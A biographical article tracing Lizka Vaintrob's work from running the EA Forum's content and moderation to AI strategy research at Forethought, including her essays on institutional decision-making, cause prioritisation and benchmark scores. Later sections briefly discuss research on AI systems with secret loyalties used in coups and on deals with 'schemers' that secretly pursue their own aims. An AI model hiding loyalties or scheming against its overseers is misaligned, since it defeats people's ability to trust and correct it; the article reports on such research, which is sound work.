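# Lizka Vaintrob: from running content on the EA Forum to AI strategy research at Forethought

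## Education and the path into effective altruism, 2019 to early 2022

Lizka Vaintrob is a researcher at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how society should handle very rapid AI progress. Before moving there in 2024, she spent almost three years at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), most of them running the non-engineering side of the Effective Altruism Forum. Her posts on the Forum make up most of the public record of her career.

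Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Its members donate to and work on causes such as global health, farmed animal welfare and reducing existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Many of them see AI as a source of that risk. Some are longtermists, who give great moral weight to how the distant future turns out.

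The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs much of the movement's shared infrastructure. It publishes a monthly newsletter and organises the EA Global conferences, which it describes as two or three days of talks, workshops and networking for several hundred to over a thousand people. Its Online Team runs the EA Forum, a public discussion site where people post research, argue over priorities and vote on each other's writing. Rethink Priorities, a separate research organisation within the movement, took on a group of visiting fellows in the summer of 2021, including Vaintrob.

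### Mathematics, literature and a sceptical start

Vaintrob double-majored in mathematics and comparative literature at Columbia University, according to Forethought's staff page *Lizka Vaintrob*, and finished in May 2021. As an undergraduate she did some mathematics research, taught, and helped to organise three summers of Canada/USA Mathcamp, a summer programme for school students who are keen on mathematics. She mostly handled the camp's events and operations, not its academic side. In *About my job* (2023), an account of her career up to that point, she credits the camp with making her more confident and better at getting things done. She had no firm plan for after college and was drifting towards academic mathematics or education.

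A friend introduced her to effective altruism in 2019. It quickly appealed to her, though she rejected much of what he told her. She thought he was wrong about existential risk from AI in the near future, and she disliked his appeals to "AI safety experts", whom she suspected of being selected for already believing in the problem. The suspicion is partly fair, because people who see no danger in AI rarely make a career of preventing it. Agreement among those who do is therefore weaker evidence than it would be without that selection, though this doesn't count against their arguments. Vaintrob also doubted that anyone could predictably improve the long-term future, and she was sceptical of putting chickens first while people were suffering. But arguments about moral uncertainty, or how to act when unsure which beings or principles matter, immediately persuaded her at least to be vegetarian.

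An argument about trade-offs in the essay "Four Ideas You Already Agree With" first won Vaintrob over. She had been maintaining that many good things are incomparable, but the argument was that people compare them whenever they act. A donor who insists that nobody can weigh a year of schooling against a cured illness still gives the money to one and not the other, and refusing to think about the comparison only means making it carelessly. Vaintrob remembers sensing that something important in her worldview was shifting.

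By 2023 she had changed her mind "pretty significantly" on AI and on animals, and had come to accept a narrower version of longtermism than the one her friend had presented. She doesn't explain these changes in that account, or in her reflections on Rethink Priorities or on leaving CEA.

Her larger difficulty in 2019 and 2020 was finding a way to contribute. She did not want to do computer science or economics, did not expect to last long at "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate from it), and believed she had no other skills the movement could use. She read, listened to podcasts and went to the first EA Student Summit, held online in October 2020, for which *APPLY NOW* (Grimes, 2020) offered students individual mentors from the movement. In early 2021 she emailed Aaron Gertler, who then ran the EA Forum, to ask how someone might use writing or art in projects that mattered.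 In *Announcing my departure from CEA (& sharing assorted notes)* (2024), Vaintrob calls the email "very timid". Gertler offered to have a call.

Vaintrob changed her plans on the advice of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free career guidance to people who want their work to do good. Its advisers told her to apply to Rethink Priorities and to defer graduate school, and she did both.

### The Rethink Priorities fellowship

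Vaintrob did her fellowship remotely, supervised by Linch Zhang. In October 2021 she described it in *Lizka's Quick takes*, her thread of shorter Forum posts, writing mostly about management. At university she had faced large papers with little support along the way, put them off, and become good at writing fifteen pages overnight. Zhang instead broke each project into steps small enough to start on, such as reading about a subject for three hours, messaging a particular person, or sharing a rough list of ideas for comment, and they set a deadline for each. When she fell behind, Zhang helped her find what was blocking the work and reorder the rest. She was surprised that being held accountable this way did not make her feel guilty.

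She came away interested in forecasting, Zhang's field, and in economics papers, which she had not expected to enjoy. She now felt able to ask about twenty-five people in the movement for help, up from about ten. She also got over her fear of posting on the Forum and came to see fairly generalist research as a possible career.

The list of what went badly is shorter. Her computer was slow and her internet connection unreliable. She had more freedom than she could use well, spent too long choosing topics, and researched some in depth, including existential risk from war between great powers, without producing anything she could publish. Some tasks became what she calls "ugh fields", tasks so associated with guilt that a person avoids thinking about them. That improved once she began telling Zhang as soon as she noticed the feeling.

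Vaintrob warned readers that the post was one-sided and that the summer might have turned her into the kind of person who likes such work. Rethink Priorities was hiring at the time, but she said nobody there had pressed her to write the post. She wrote it because she had arrived with misconceptions and thought a post like this would have helped her. A second visiting fellow, posting as 22tom, replied with a comparison that he wrote without consulting anyone at the organisation. He shared her high opinion of the managers but found remote work "super challenging" and struggled with feeling out of his depth among very able colleagues.

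### Early research

During the fellowship, Vaintrob wrote several posts, including a list of ten humanities research projects for longtermists, recorded on Rethink Priorities' *Lizka V* page, and others on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices can serve as forecasts. While finishing the work on prediction markets, she tried to estimate how much good it might do and found that she did not understand the cause it belonged to, which the movement calls "improving institutional decision-making". This led her to write *Disentangling "improving institutional decision-making"* (2021).

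Vaintrob argues there that the phrase covers two different projects. Value-neutral work helps institutions to decide better whatever they happen to want; new forecasting tools and voting reform are examples. Value-oriented work either changes what institutions want or helps only those whose aims are already good. To compare the two she proposes a rough formula:

Benefit = value-alignment × decision quality × other factors

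An institution's impact is the product of its value-alignment (how closely its aims match the general good), its decision quality (how well it pursues those aims) and other factors, including its power. Improving decision quality therefore increases the benefit if alignment is positive and the harm if it is negative. For illustration, raising decision quality from 2 to 4 doubles the benefit from 6 to 12 at an institution with an alignment of +3, but doubles the harm from 6 to 12 at one with an alignment of −3. A decision tool that spreads evenly to both has no net benefit.

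Vaintrob's best guess was that institutions are slightly benign on average, which would favour spreading good tools widely. She hesitated because a few very harmful ones might outweigh the rest, and named the farming industry and research that makes viruses more dangerous as possible cases. She did not believe that well-meaning institutions would adopt better tools sooner, because she had seen efficient institutions that do harm and benign ones that are slow to change. She concluded that anyone promoting a general-purpose decision tool as effective altruism should explain how it will reach the right institutions or also improve institutions' aims.

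Vaintrob describes the formula as a heuristic, and its two main terms are hard to separate. A Forum commenter asked where to place a health organisation that exists to help patients but uses predatory practices to enrich its insiders. Reforming it could count as improving either its alignment or its decision-making. Vaintrob had noticed a related oddity. A well-meaning group so incompetent that it damages its own cause has negative decision quality, so under her formula, improving its aims further makes its impact worse.

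She applied the framework later that year in *Issues with Futarchy* (2021). Futarchy is the economist Robin Hanson's proposal for a government in which citizens vote on a measure of national welfare and markets choose the policies. Traders bet on what the measure will be if a policy passes and on what it will be if the policy fails, and the policy passes if the first price is higher. Enthusiasts in the movement argued that even a small chance of improving nearly all policymaking was worth funding. Vaintrob replied that this reasoning ignores the downside, because a badly built futarchy could become rule by the rich or efficiently pursue a bad measure. For example, if the measure leaned heavily on GDP, a law making everyone spend an hour a day handing each other $100 bills would pass. Futarchy is also weak at accounting for distant effects. A trader who finds a price 10% wrong has good reason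 to correct it if the bet pays out in a year, but over twenty years the same gain comes to about half a percent a year. She concluded that the movement should not spend resources on promoting futarchy, but she called simpler uses, such as markets that inform voters, quite promising.

These essays also help to date her change of mind. She had earlier balked at helping chickens, but by the autumn of 2021 she was listing animal farming among the possible sources of overwhelming harm and criticizing futarchy for undervaluing existential risks. She barely mentions AI in either essay.

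### The Events Team and Gertler's invitation

While still at Rethink Priorities, Vaintrob applied to be an Events Generalist at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). She applied because the job looked fairly interesting, the employer had "effective altruism" in its name, she wanted to try operations work, and she wanted a job. *CEA's events team* (CEA, 2021) lists her tasks as communications and help with impact analysis, and describes a team that was understaffed and in the middle of a difficult transition. The understaffing and transition may explain why Vaintrob, a new graduate, got a lot of responsibility when she had expected little. In her second week, she was one of perhaps two people from the team at the Meta Coordination Forum, a September meeting of forty people who work on the effective altruism movement itself. During that meeting, the team decided to double the size of EA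 Global London, which was about a month away.

The conference took place on 29–31 October 2021, during a COVID wave. CEA had planned for 500 people but raised the capacity to about 1,000. An attendee objected in *Should EA Global London 2021 have been expanded?* (2021) that these conferences had drawn too many applicants for years, so CEA should have foreseen the demand. They also complained that CEA had published no estimate of the added infection risk, and that people who had already booked were unlikely to cancel even if they would never have signed up for the larger event.

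The long reply almost certainly came from Vaintrob, since its writer had just joined the Events Team to do communications and impact assessment. She conceded that the team should have planned earlier and explained itself better. She wrote that the applications had been surprising for their quality rather than their number. She had at first thought the expansion "insane", but in a conversation with her manager, Amy Labenz, she realised that she had been thinking only of people who already had a place and would now get a more chaotic conference. She had overlooked people who could come only if the event grew, and who might otherwise miss a funder, a collaborator or a recruit for an AI safety start-up. She also argued that crowding mattered most for infection, and that a second venue and marquees had kept the added risk well below double.

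Her claim that the expansion roughly doubled the event's value is plausible, but it partly reflects how CEA measured value. CEA multiplied attendance by the average number of new connections people reported, so doubling attendance would double the score unless the average fell. A connection meant someone they would feel comfortable asking for a favour. Before the conference, CEA projected 950 people in London with 8.3 connections each and 850 online with 4 each, or 11,285 connections in total. The reply also cited a survey in which most attendees were content, but the survey could not include people who had stayed away because of COVID, and the critic knew several of them.

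In *Announcing my retirement* (2021), Gertler wrote that 10 December would be his last day as CEA's Content Specialist, the post responsible for the Forum's content and the newsletter, before he moved to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He told Vaintrob that she would be "a strong candidate" to succeed him, though he thought it a slim chance given her current position, and offered to let her know when applications opened. *About my job* looks back at his messages and gives three reasons he approached her: her Forum writing, her performance on the Events Team, and a recommendation from Zhang, whom Gertler had consulted. The Forum writing and Zhang's recommendation came out of the summer at Rethink Priorities.

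Vaintrob dreaded raising the matter with Labenz, who had managed her for only a few months, but Labenz told her, "I think you should absolutely apply!" Vaintrob applied, fairly sure she would not get far, and took over from Gertler in early 2022.

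## Running the content side of the EA Forum, 2022 to 2024

Vaintrob's new title, Content Specialist, meant little to most people. She and JP Addison, an engineer on the Online Team, once tried to find a clearer one, considered "Forum Gardener", and gave up. In her introductory post to Forum users, she said her work included two newsletters, contests, workshops, feedback on drafts, some moderation and generally encouraging people to post. She also advised the engineers on changes to the site, sometimes after interviewing users. She was still the only person on the content side in July 2023.

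The Forum Digest is a weekly email of recommended Forum posts, and the EA Newsletter is monthly. In *AMA* (2023), a thread in which the Forum team took questions from users, Vaintrob said the Digest had about 10,000 subscribers and the Newsletter about 59,000. She skimmed the Forum and other sites, picked what to feature, sometimes asked others about her choices, and wrote summaries for the Newsletter. When choosing posts for the Digest, she gave little weight to karma, the score a post earns from readers' votes, though if she was unsure about a popular post, she tended to include it. From September 2022, the team also curated posts, making selected ones more prominent on the site.

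Vaintrob published her task lists for three separate weeks in *About my job*. In the week of 28 December 2022, she put together the Digest, curated posts and worked on an ongoing moderation incident. She also clarified the guide to discussion norms, set up procedures for unusual moderation cases, and looked into splitting up the page for newcomers. She wrote a brief for a possible website on AI safety because the team expected OpenAI's next language model, GPT-4, to bring a surge of attention. She posted in a new forecasting subforum to encourage activity there, but it closed about five weeks later, along with three others, because hardly anyone used them. She spent much of the first week of September 2023 on hiring.

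Some users doubted that the Forum was worth the money. Addison told them in the question thread that the Online Team spent about $2 million a year, three quarters of it on eight full-time staff. John Salter called the Forum "a glorified subreddit" and pointed out that some Reddit volunteers handle far more content. Another user replied that they knew of no open, busy space on Reddit with moderation as good. Nuño Sempere later objected that the Forum could be very valuable as a whole while the last $1.8 million spent on it added little. His objection is sound, but it applies more to the engineers' work than to Vaintrob's, because content and moderation did not take up most of the budget.

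### Moderation and facilitation

When Vaintrob arrived, a few moderators with little time did everything from calming arguments to deleting spam, mostly without set procedures. Her main change was to separate the routine work, known as facilitation, from the rest of moderation and give most of it to part-time contractors.

A facilitator checks each new account, approves it or removes it as spam, and tags new posts by topic. In 2022 the Forum removed about 2,550 spam accounts, up from 806 in 2021. The increase partly reflects a few clean-up drives, so spam itself may not have tripled. Vaintrob guessed that trolls and spam took the facilitators only half an hour to two hours a week in total. Some spam accounts were easy to spot, such as one named "TAXI-Vienna-CALL-7777777777", but by mid-2023 some spammers seemed to be using AI to write plausible comments.

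Moderators deal with how people treat each other. The rules in *Guide to norms on the Forum*, which Vaintrob helped to write, ask users to be kind, stay on topic and be honest. When someone may have broken a rule, a moderator raises the case in a shared Slack channel, preferably with a proposed response. Vaintrob introduced default procedures, templates and a log of past incidents, which should make it easier to treat similar cases alike. She and a colleague also wrote the principles later published as *Some moderation team principles* (Addison and Vaintrob, 2025). Under these, a moderator can usually issue a warning alone but must consult the team before banning anyone. Moderators should also ask themselves whether their response would make sense as a general policy, and whether they are being harsh on someone for criticising something they like. Often a request is enough. For example, users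 in an unproductive thread have taken a break and come back later when moderators asked them to.

In *EA Forum content and moderator positions* (2023), Vaintrob advertised for more moderators, at $40 an hour for about three hours a week. Facilitators earned $30 an hour. The team then had about four active moderators, including her and Addison. One reader thought fewer people working longer hours would do better. Vaintrob wanted more people because incidents come in surges and newcomers would bring other points of view. In the same post, Lorenzo Buonanno, one of the moderators, described the least pleasant part of the work. He had once had to publicly warn a writer he admired over a comment he agreed with and had upvoted.

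### The criticism contest and other events

In June 2022 Vaintrob, Fin Moorhouse and Joshua Teperowski Monrad launched a contest that offered at least $100,000 for critical work on effective altruism's ideas, organisations or practices. In *Announcing a contest* (2022), they argued that the movement gets less good criticism than it needs. An unprofitable company eventually closes, but a charity can keep raising money even if it achieves little, so it has more need of critics. They also feared that as the movement grew, its members would defer to each other too much.

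At least two judges read every entry, and no judge could veto a winner. The contest drew 341 entries, and the panel gave a total of $120,000 to 31 of them. Alex Bates won the largest award, $25,000, for rebuilding the cost-effectiveness model of the charity evaluator GiveWell and showing how it could handle uncertainty better. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for reviewing an influential forecast of when very advanced AI might arrive and questioning whether the AI designs of 2022 would scale that far. Lukas Gloor also won $20,000, for a new approach to population ethics, the study of how to weigh the interests of people who may never exist. Perhaps the clearest practical effect came from a $1,000 entry, which argued that the benefits of deworming fade faster than GiveWell's model allowed. GiveWell accepted the argument and said that making the change earlier would have redirected $2–8 million in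 grants.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2022), in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, objected that the contest welcomed criticism of the movement's tactics but not of its framework. He listed 21 assumptions that he thought it took for granted, including utilitarianism and the emphasis on what people can measure. The organisers wanted to reward work that changed their minds about something important, and he thought they should have judged entries on that alone, not also on whether they were constructive, focused and relevant to the movement's ability to do good. Someone who thinks the whole approach is mistaken may have no specific improvement to suggest, and Mowshowitz considered demanding one a common way of preventing criticism. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* (2022), made the opposite complaint, that the movement likes criticism too much.

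Vaintrob replied in her departure post that she is interested in fundamental criticism, though she thinks it is harder to do well, and that some of what people had assumed about her intentions was untrue. This answers doubts about her sincerity but not Mowshowitz's objection, which was about the effect of the organisers' criteria. He had written that he did not think they were doing it deliberately. The results give him some support. One judge suspected that the more an entry challenged the movement's foundations, the less likely it was to make clear recommendations, which were one of the things the judges were looking for. But Gloor's entry dealt with more than tactics, and Michael Nielsen won $5,000 for a broad critique of the movement that warned, among other things, of "EA judo", the habit of telling outside critics that they have only made the case for effective altruism stronger. Mowshowitz's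 essay won $1,000. He later said that in a sense this proved his point, and that he wouldn't bother to write it again.

The prize money came from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. FTX collapsed in November 2022, soon after the winners were known, and a reader of Mowshowitz's essay later complained that the contest had done nothing to prevent it. One essay the judges considered argued that relying on Bankman-Fried's money gave the movement a conflict of interest. It came closer to the problem than most of the winners, though it did not warn of fraud. It received no prize, but one judge publicly recommended it afterwards.

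In *December 16 (and 17-18) will be Draft Amnesty Days* (2022), Vaintrob announced her next event, inviting people to post unfinished drafts and ideas they weren't sure they endorsed, because many of these would otherwise never appear. Commenting on *Today is Draft Amnesty Day (December 16-18)* (2022), Vaidehi Agarwalla reported missing the notice, said that several people had posted a day late, and asked for a longer window. The Forum team extended the event to a week in 2024, and *Draft Amnesty 2026* shows that it has continued.

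In 2023 Vaintrob ran the Donation Election, in which Forum users voted on how to divide a donation fund. She also helped her former manager Ben West run two events, EA Strategy Fortnight and the AI Pause Debate, which was about whether to pause the development of advanced AI. In her departure post she wrote, without assessing the events in detail, that she had become more convinced over time that such events are worthwhile. She had given one reason in the question thread: she had been keeping track of topics that people discussed privately but not on the Forum, and most of them came up during Strategy Fortnight.

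### Karma and the Community section

Vaintrob's argument with the most visible effect on the Forum, made with West, was about karma, which helps to decide which posts stay on the front page. They argued that posts about the community collect more votes than their value warrants, because almost everyone in the movement has some interest in the movement itself, whereas few readers can judge a technical report. Suppose 300 readers each get one unit of value from a post about conference etiquette, and 40 readers each get ten units from a report on vaccines. The report does more good, 400 units against 300, but if each of these readers casts one vote, it gets only 40 votes against 300. Someone who thinks community discussion is important can still accept the argument.

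Vaintrob's own data modestly support this. She compared posts she chose for the Digest, leaving out the top three or so in each issue. Those about the community averaged about 100 karma and the others about 80. She called this a bad check because it relied on her own sense of which posts were similar in quality.

The team had already tried giving community posts less weight, but only for new users. On 10 February 2023 it began a larger test, which Vaintrob, Phadke and Clifford (2023) announced in *"Community" posts have their own section, subforums are closing, and more*. Posts that mattered mainly through their effect on the movement moved to a separate section, which sat lower on the front page and showed three posts at a time. Only moderators and facilitators could apply the "Community" tag, because the team worried that authors would try to avoid it.

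The team kept the section. Of 45 people who answered a survey, 73% rated it above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, and at least twenty interviews were also mostly favourable. Vaintrob, Stenlund and colleagues (2023), in *Design changes & the community section (Forum update March 2023)*, reported that engagement with community posts had fallen by 8%, but engagement with the whole Forum by 7%. Ben Millwood, a user, saw a tension between people saying they liked the change because they were spending less time on posts they regretted reading, and the team reassuring them that those posts had lost hardly any readers. The two declines are too similar to show that the section changed what people read, and the team had no control group.

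Vaintrob also felt that discussions had become healthier. Another user suggested that the previous winter's scandals had made discussions worse than usual, and she acknowledged that she wasn't sure her claim held over a longer period.

Some people suspected that the section was there to hide criticism of CEA. One commenter wrote in February that members would feel silenced just when the FTX fraud had made it more acceptable to dissent. Vaintrob, one of the people most involved in the decision, denied that the section was meant to hide criticism and said the team's reasons were the ones it had published. The evidence mostly supports her. Before he left in 2021, well before FTX collapsed, Gertler had been hearing complaints that community posts were crowding out others. The team also refused to exempt organisations' own updates from the section, because an exemption would have favoured those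 updates over posts criticising the same organisations.

Even so, criticism of CEA is nearly always posted as a community post, so the section makes it less prominent whatever the motive. The tag could also be applied in a biased way. In a comment on *The 'community' tag is problematic* (2025), Agarwalla pointed out that an opinion piece about there being too many AI safety researchers had the tag, while a grantmaker's call for more work on building up the field did not.

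### Working at CEA

Vaintrob had assumed that CEA's official values were "probably just words", and was surprised to see colleagues act on them. When she kept putting off a batch of emails because she would have to learn to do a mail merge, West offered to set it up for her. Staff used the phrase "watch team backup" when they wanted to check that a colleague hadn't overlooked something, which made it easier to point out a possible mistake without offending them.

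She found it harder to work in public. Small errors were very visible, and conversations at professional events turned to the Forum so often that she sometimes skipped them. People read a CEA strategy into her wording of an announcement or her choices for the Digest. The closest thing to one she could remember was in the 2023 giving season, when staff from several teams agreed to make donating more prominent in the movement. She also felt she had to prove that her personal opinions weren't influencing her work, and thinks this sometimes made her flinch away from inconvenient beliefs.

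Moderation took little of her time but drained her. At times she checked the Forum as soon as she woke up and again right before bed, even on weekends, and she could keep thinking about an unresolved incident for days. She thinks moderating probably damaged some of her relationships, though she notes that other moderators seem much less affected. During what she calls the worst period, which she doesn't date, West and Buonanno were the only other active moderators. Buonanno had joined the team five days before FTX collapsed, and a commenter, Chris Leong, supposed that moderating during the collapse must have been very stressful.

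By her own count, Vaintrob published about 145 posts while at CEA, many of them announcements or links. Longer projects suffered because something else was always due. She thought the Newsletter was valuable and had many ideas for improving it, but she never seriously tried to. By the time she was assembling each issue, she had little energy left to experiment. In July 2023 the team advertised for a second Content Specialist, who would probably take over most or all of her responsibilities within six months.

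## The move to Forethought and a way of doing research

Vaintrob handed over most of her Forum duties during 2024. By October, Toby Tremlett was the contact for the Forum and Addison was running moderation. Vaintrob had spent some months mostly on other things, including projects elsewhere in CEA and job applications, and had narrowed her options to two. One was a programme of courses at CEA. The other was research, or explaining existing research, on how society can prepare for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. She had in mind topics other than alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

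In her departure post of 3 October 2024, Vaintrob wrote that she had joined Forethought as a Research Fellow to study explosive growth, a possible period in which AI makes the economy and technology advance many times faster than they do now. The position was temporary by default, and she wrote that she wouldn't be too surprised to end up back at CEA. She stayed on the moderation team as an adviser. At first she received less than a tenth of the email and Slack messages she had dealt with at CEA, where she had struggled to concentrate on any one project.

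### Forethought

Forethought was a few months old when she arrived. Its launch statement, *Forethought: a new AI macrostrategy group* (2025), dates its start to mid-2024 and names four founders: Max Dalton, the philosopher William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. They thought AI might be doing most AI research within two to eight years, and that this could bring a rush of problems that alignment alone would not solve, such as new weapons, automated armies and the question of what rights to give digital minds. They also wanted to work out what a very good future would look like, since most earlier longtermist work had focused on avoiding catastrophe.

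In one of the papers featured in Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a leader who can replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems no longer needs human supporters to stage a coup. They propose that AI developers audit their systems for secret loyalties. According to Manifund's fundraising page *Research on how to navigate the transition*, Forethought produced more than 20 papers in its first year.

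In October 2025 Forethought had nine people, six of them researchers. Vaintrob guessed that perhaps 50 people worldwide were giving this kind of work much of their attention. Forethought's *About us* page now lists a team of 14, including Linch Zhang, who had supervised her at Rethink Priorities. Vaintrob is not on that list, though Forethought also has affiliates and fellows. She is listed as a researcher on both her staff page and her Forum profile.

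Dalton directs the organisation and manages most of its staff. He used to be Executive Director of CEA, according to Forethought's *Max Dalton*. In the autumn of 2025 he asked Vaintrob to help draft a notice about job openings. She warned him that anything she wrote would be idiosyncratic and include criticism, and he told her to go ahead. She wrote *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought (maybe)* (2025), which is the main source on how she works there.

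Dalton's management resembles what had helped her at Rethink Priorities. He asks whether she really endorses what she is working on, helps her get past obstacles, and sets deadlines for turning messy notes and diagrams into a readable document. He has also helped with her sleep schedule. She used to worry about whether her ideas fell within Forethought's scope, so they agreed that she would work on whatever seemed important and he would tell her if she strayed too far. As of October 2025, he hadn't needed to. She also felt that having someone expect her to understand these questions made it easier to ignore her sense that she wasn't "the kind of person" who should be thinking about them.

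At first she worked more on ideas that other people suggested, which she thought was a reasonable way to start. A year later she was choosing essentially all of her projects herself, with comments from colleagues. She still felt drawn to work she expected them to approve of, and sometimes resisted this with Dalton's help. She didn't want complete independence because she thought it would make her work worse.

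### Criticisms and replies

Vaintrob's main criticism was that the team's views were too alike. She thought most of Forethought's work relied on a fairly narrow set of ideas about AI, roughly those of Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has advised Open Philanthropy, and of Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research. In her view, researchers were partly deferring to the same ideas. Someone who borrows a model this way may not notice that they reject one of its background assumptions, and a proposal that combines several borrowed models may be incoherent.

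Her example was the proposal to make deals with "schemers", AI systems that secretly pursue their own aims. Such a deal might offer a system something it wants in return for revealing itself. Vaintrob suspected that these proposals rest on many assumptions about what kind of entity the AI would be. More generally, she was wary of reasoning about what AI systems will have an incentive to do. She expected it to fail in some of the ways it fails for states and large bureaucracies, which often don't behave like a single person with a goal.

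She had other complaints about the team. Her colleagues tended towards welfarism, which judges outcomes by how well off they leave everyone, and often used utility functions, which give each outcome a number for how desirable it is. She wanted more attention to virtues, rights and relationships. She also thought they were too quick to look for solvable problems instead of trying to understand what was going to happen. She wanted joint projects to go more smoothly and feedback to come at better times.

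A colleague who replied to her post agreed that most of the team held views somewhat similar to those of Carlsmith, Shlegeris and Greenblatt but, unlike her, thought this was "mostly not via deferral". The colleague agreed that the team leaned towards welfarism, though often without endorsing it on reflection. They also pointed out that staff had trained in subjects as different as history and computer science, and that Vaintrob herself added some of the variety she was asking for.

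The disagreement about deference matters because six researchers' agreement is some evidence for a view if they reached it separately, but adds little if they all took it from the same three people. Neither Vaintrob nor her colleague gave evidence that would settle this. Hiring may also partly explain the agreement, because people who already think this way are more likely to apply and to seem like good candidates. Vaintrob had suspected the same of "AI safety experts" in 2019.

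Several colleagues shared her worry. A research fellow who had joined six weeks earlier feared that Forethought was "a bit of an echo chamber". MacAskill, who didn't want people to think they had to share his worldview to join, listed subjects the team disagreed on, including the risk of an AI takeover, whether to pause AI development, and whether deals with AI systems make sense. These were disagreements about conclusions, but Vaintrob's complaint was partly about her colleagues' starting assumptions. She thought that even the usual way of talking about "alignment" or "an AI" might build in assumptions that Forethought's work should not always rely on.

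They also disagreed about how far to widen the range. One colleague agreed with her about 80%, but thought it would be frustrating to hire people with very different starting points, such as those who see AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will depend mostly on how people deploy it, and suggested inviting them for a week instead. Vaintrob didn't want people firmly attached to one perspective either, and said that work based on the belief that AI will change little was out of scope. On this point she was less open to outside views than some of the people she was criticising. Another colleague thought that someone with that belief could usefully write up their reasons and engage with the counterarguments.

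Colleagues also disagreed about whether to focus on solving problems or understanding them. One worried, like Vaintrob, that constantly asking what would have the most impact can kill curiosity, but reported that others wanted more of that pressure. They thought that most work on the future of AI is poor and won't matter, and that a researcher can easily fill the day with interesting but pointless questions. Vaintrob's preference for understanding is easier to defend in a field this new, where people may not yet have identified the right problems. But it makes failure harder to notice, since a researcher who is trying to understand something has no obvious point at which to admit that the work isn't making progress.

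A colleague disagreed most directly with the complaint about collaboration, replying that most of Forethought's papers have several authors and that most of those collaborations had gone well. Vaintrob's example of a bad one was an estimate she worked on soon after arriving, comparing the value of Forethought's area of work with that of technical AI safety. She had come to think the project "pretty misguided", partly because she and a collaborator had not properly agreed on what they were doing. The colleague agreed it had mostly failed but noted that it had led to her essay on such estimates.

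### "ITN 201"

That essay, "ITN 201", appeared in August 2025. It deals with a method that effective altruists use to decide which problems deserve more money or work. One way to write it is:

Good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Importance is the value of solving the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. Neglectedness is the size of an extra dollar relative to current spending, so it falls as spending rises. Vaintrob thinks the method works well for quick comparisons of narrow, similar problems, such as malaria and diabetes. For broad or speculative problems, she suspects it often just turns the author's existing opinion into numbers.

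One of the pitfalls she describes, the "cause-stuffing pump", shows how this can happen without dishonesty. It involves a rule of thumb that most solvable problems differ in tractability by no more than a factor of 100. The rule assumes that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. If one problem is ten times less tractable than another, it takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to make as much progress as a single doubling makes on the other. Few solvable problems seem that hard, and few are much easier than normal, so differences greater than a factor of 100 should be rare.

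Vaintrob's example is a plan to vaccinate 100 people. Suppose $10,000 has gone into it so far and another $10,000 would vaccinate 50 of them. The formula gives 100 × 0.5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.005 vaccinations per extra dollar. Now redefine the problem to include another 100,000 unvaccinated people in a war zone, whom nobody is spending money on and nobody can reach. Importance rises by a factor of about 1,000 and neglectedness stays the same. Someone who applies the rule of thumb will cut tractability by a factor of at most 100, from 0.5 to 0.005. The formula now gives 100,100 × 0.005 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.05 vaccinations per dollar, which makes the plan look ten times better. But the next $10,000 still vaccinates the same 50 people. They are now about 0.05% of the problem, so tractability should have fallen by a factor of about 1,000.

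Vaintrob admits she made this mistake in documents about preparing for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. A full solution to that problem might include dividing up the resources of other galaxies well, which would add enormously to the problem's estimated importance even if nobody today can affect how those resources are divided. She still considers the area pressing, but mostly for reasons that don't depend on these estimates.

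Another pitfall is to define a problem broadly when judging its importance and narrowly when judging its neglectedness. Her example is "improving institutional decision-making", the cause she had tried to disentangle in 2021. Someone might count the whole benefit of saner institutions but only the few people who work under that label, ignoring everyone else who improves them. Her remedy is to start from the work that extra money would pay for and count only the part of the problem that this work could affect.

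A commenter went further and argued that it is always better to estimate the cost-effectiveness of specific projects. This avoids the cause-stuffing pump, because a project has a budget and a list of things it will do. It helps less with choosing between whole fields, where many of the projects don't exist yet. Vaintrob suggested something in between. For technical AI safety, she imagined adding about 400 people like those already in the field, and asked how much one would pay for another year of progress like the last, perhaps halved because the easiest work comes first.

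### Measuring AI progress

Her writing on AI benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, raises a similar doubt about what a number measures. It began with a short note in *Lizka's Quick takes* on 1 February 2025, where she wrote that she found it hard to tell how quickly the kind of AI that worried her was approaching. People use the same terms for several kinds of very powerful AI, and progress on benchmarks can differ from progress that matters. She suggested plotting the breadth of a system's abilities separately from its strength at the most relevant ones. She also wondered which narrow set of abilities would best track the risk, and proposed either everything needed for AI research or long-term planning combined with technical skill. One reader doubted that superhuman coding alone would be very dangerous and thought a system would also need roughly human-level planning and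 deception.

Three days later she added a list of ways that benchmarks can mislead. For example, developers may train models to do well on a particular test, or test questions may leak into the training data. Some test designers also choose questions because current models fail them, which makes those models look weaker than they are and exaggerates the next models' improvement.

A year later, in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026), Vaintrob focused on the vertical axis of charts that plot benchmark scores over time. Most benchmarks are collections of tasks, scored by the share a model completes. She argues that such scores can roughly rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, because the gap between two scores depends on which tasks the designer happened to include.

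Suppose AI masters one more of five equal levels of difficulty each year. A test with 20 problems at each level gives scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%. A test with 80 problems at the third level and five at each of the others gives 5, 10, 90, 95 and 100%. The first set of scores shows steady progress, while the second, from the same models, seems to show a breakthrough followed by a plateau.

Vaintrob's real example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems with a harder tier added later. A jump of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems, which could come from a general advance in mathematical ability or from one new skill that happened to apply to 60 similar problems. Even the ranking of two models can be doubtful, as in December 2025, when one Gemini 3 model seemed to be ahead on the main set and another on the harder tier.

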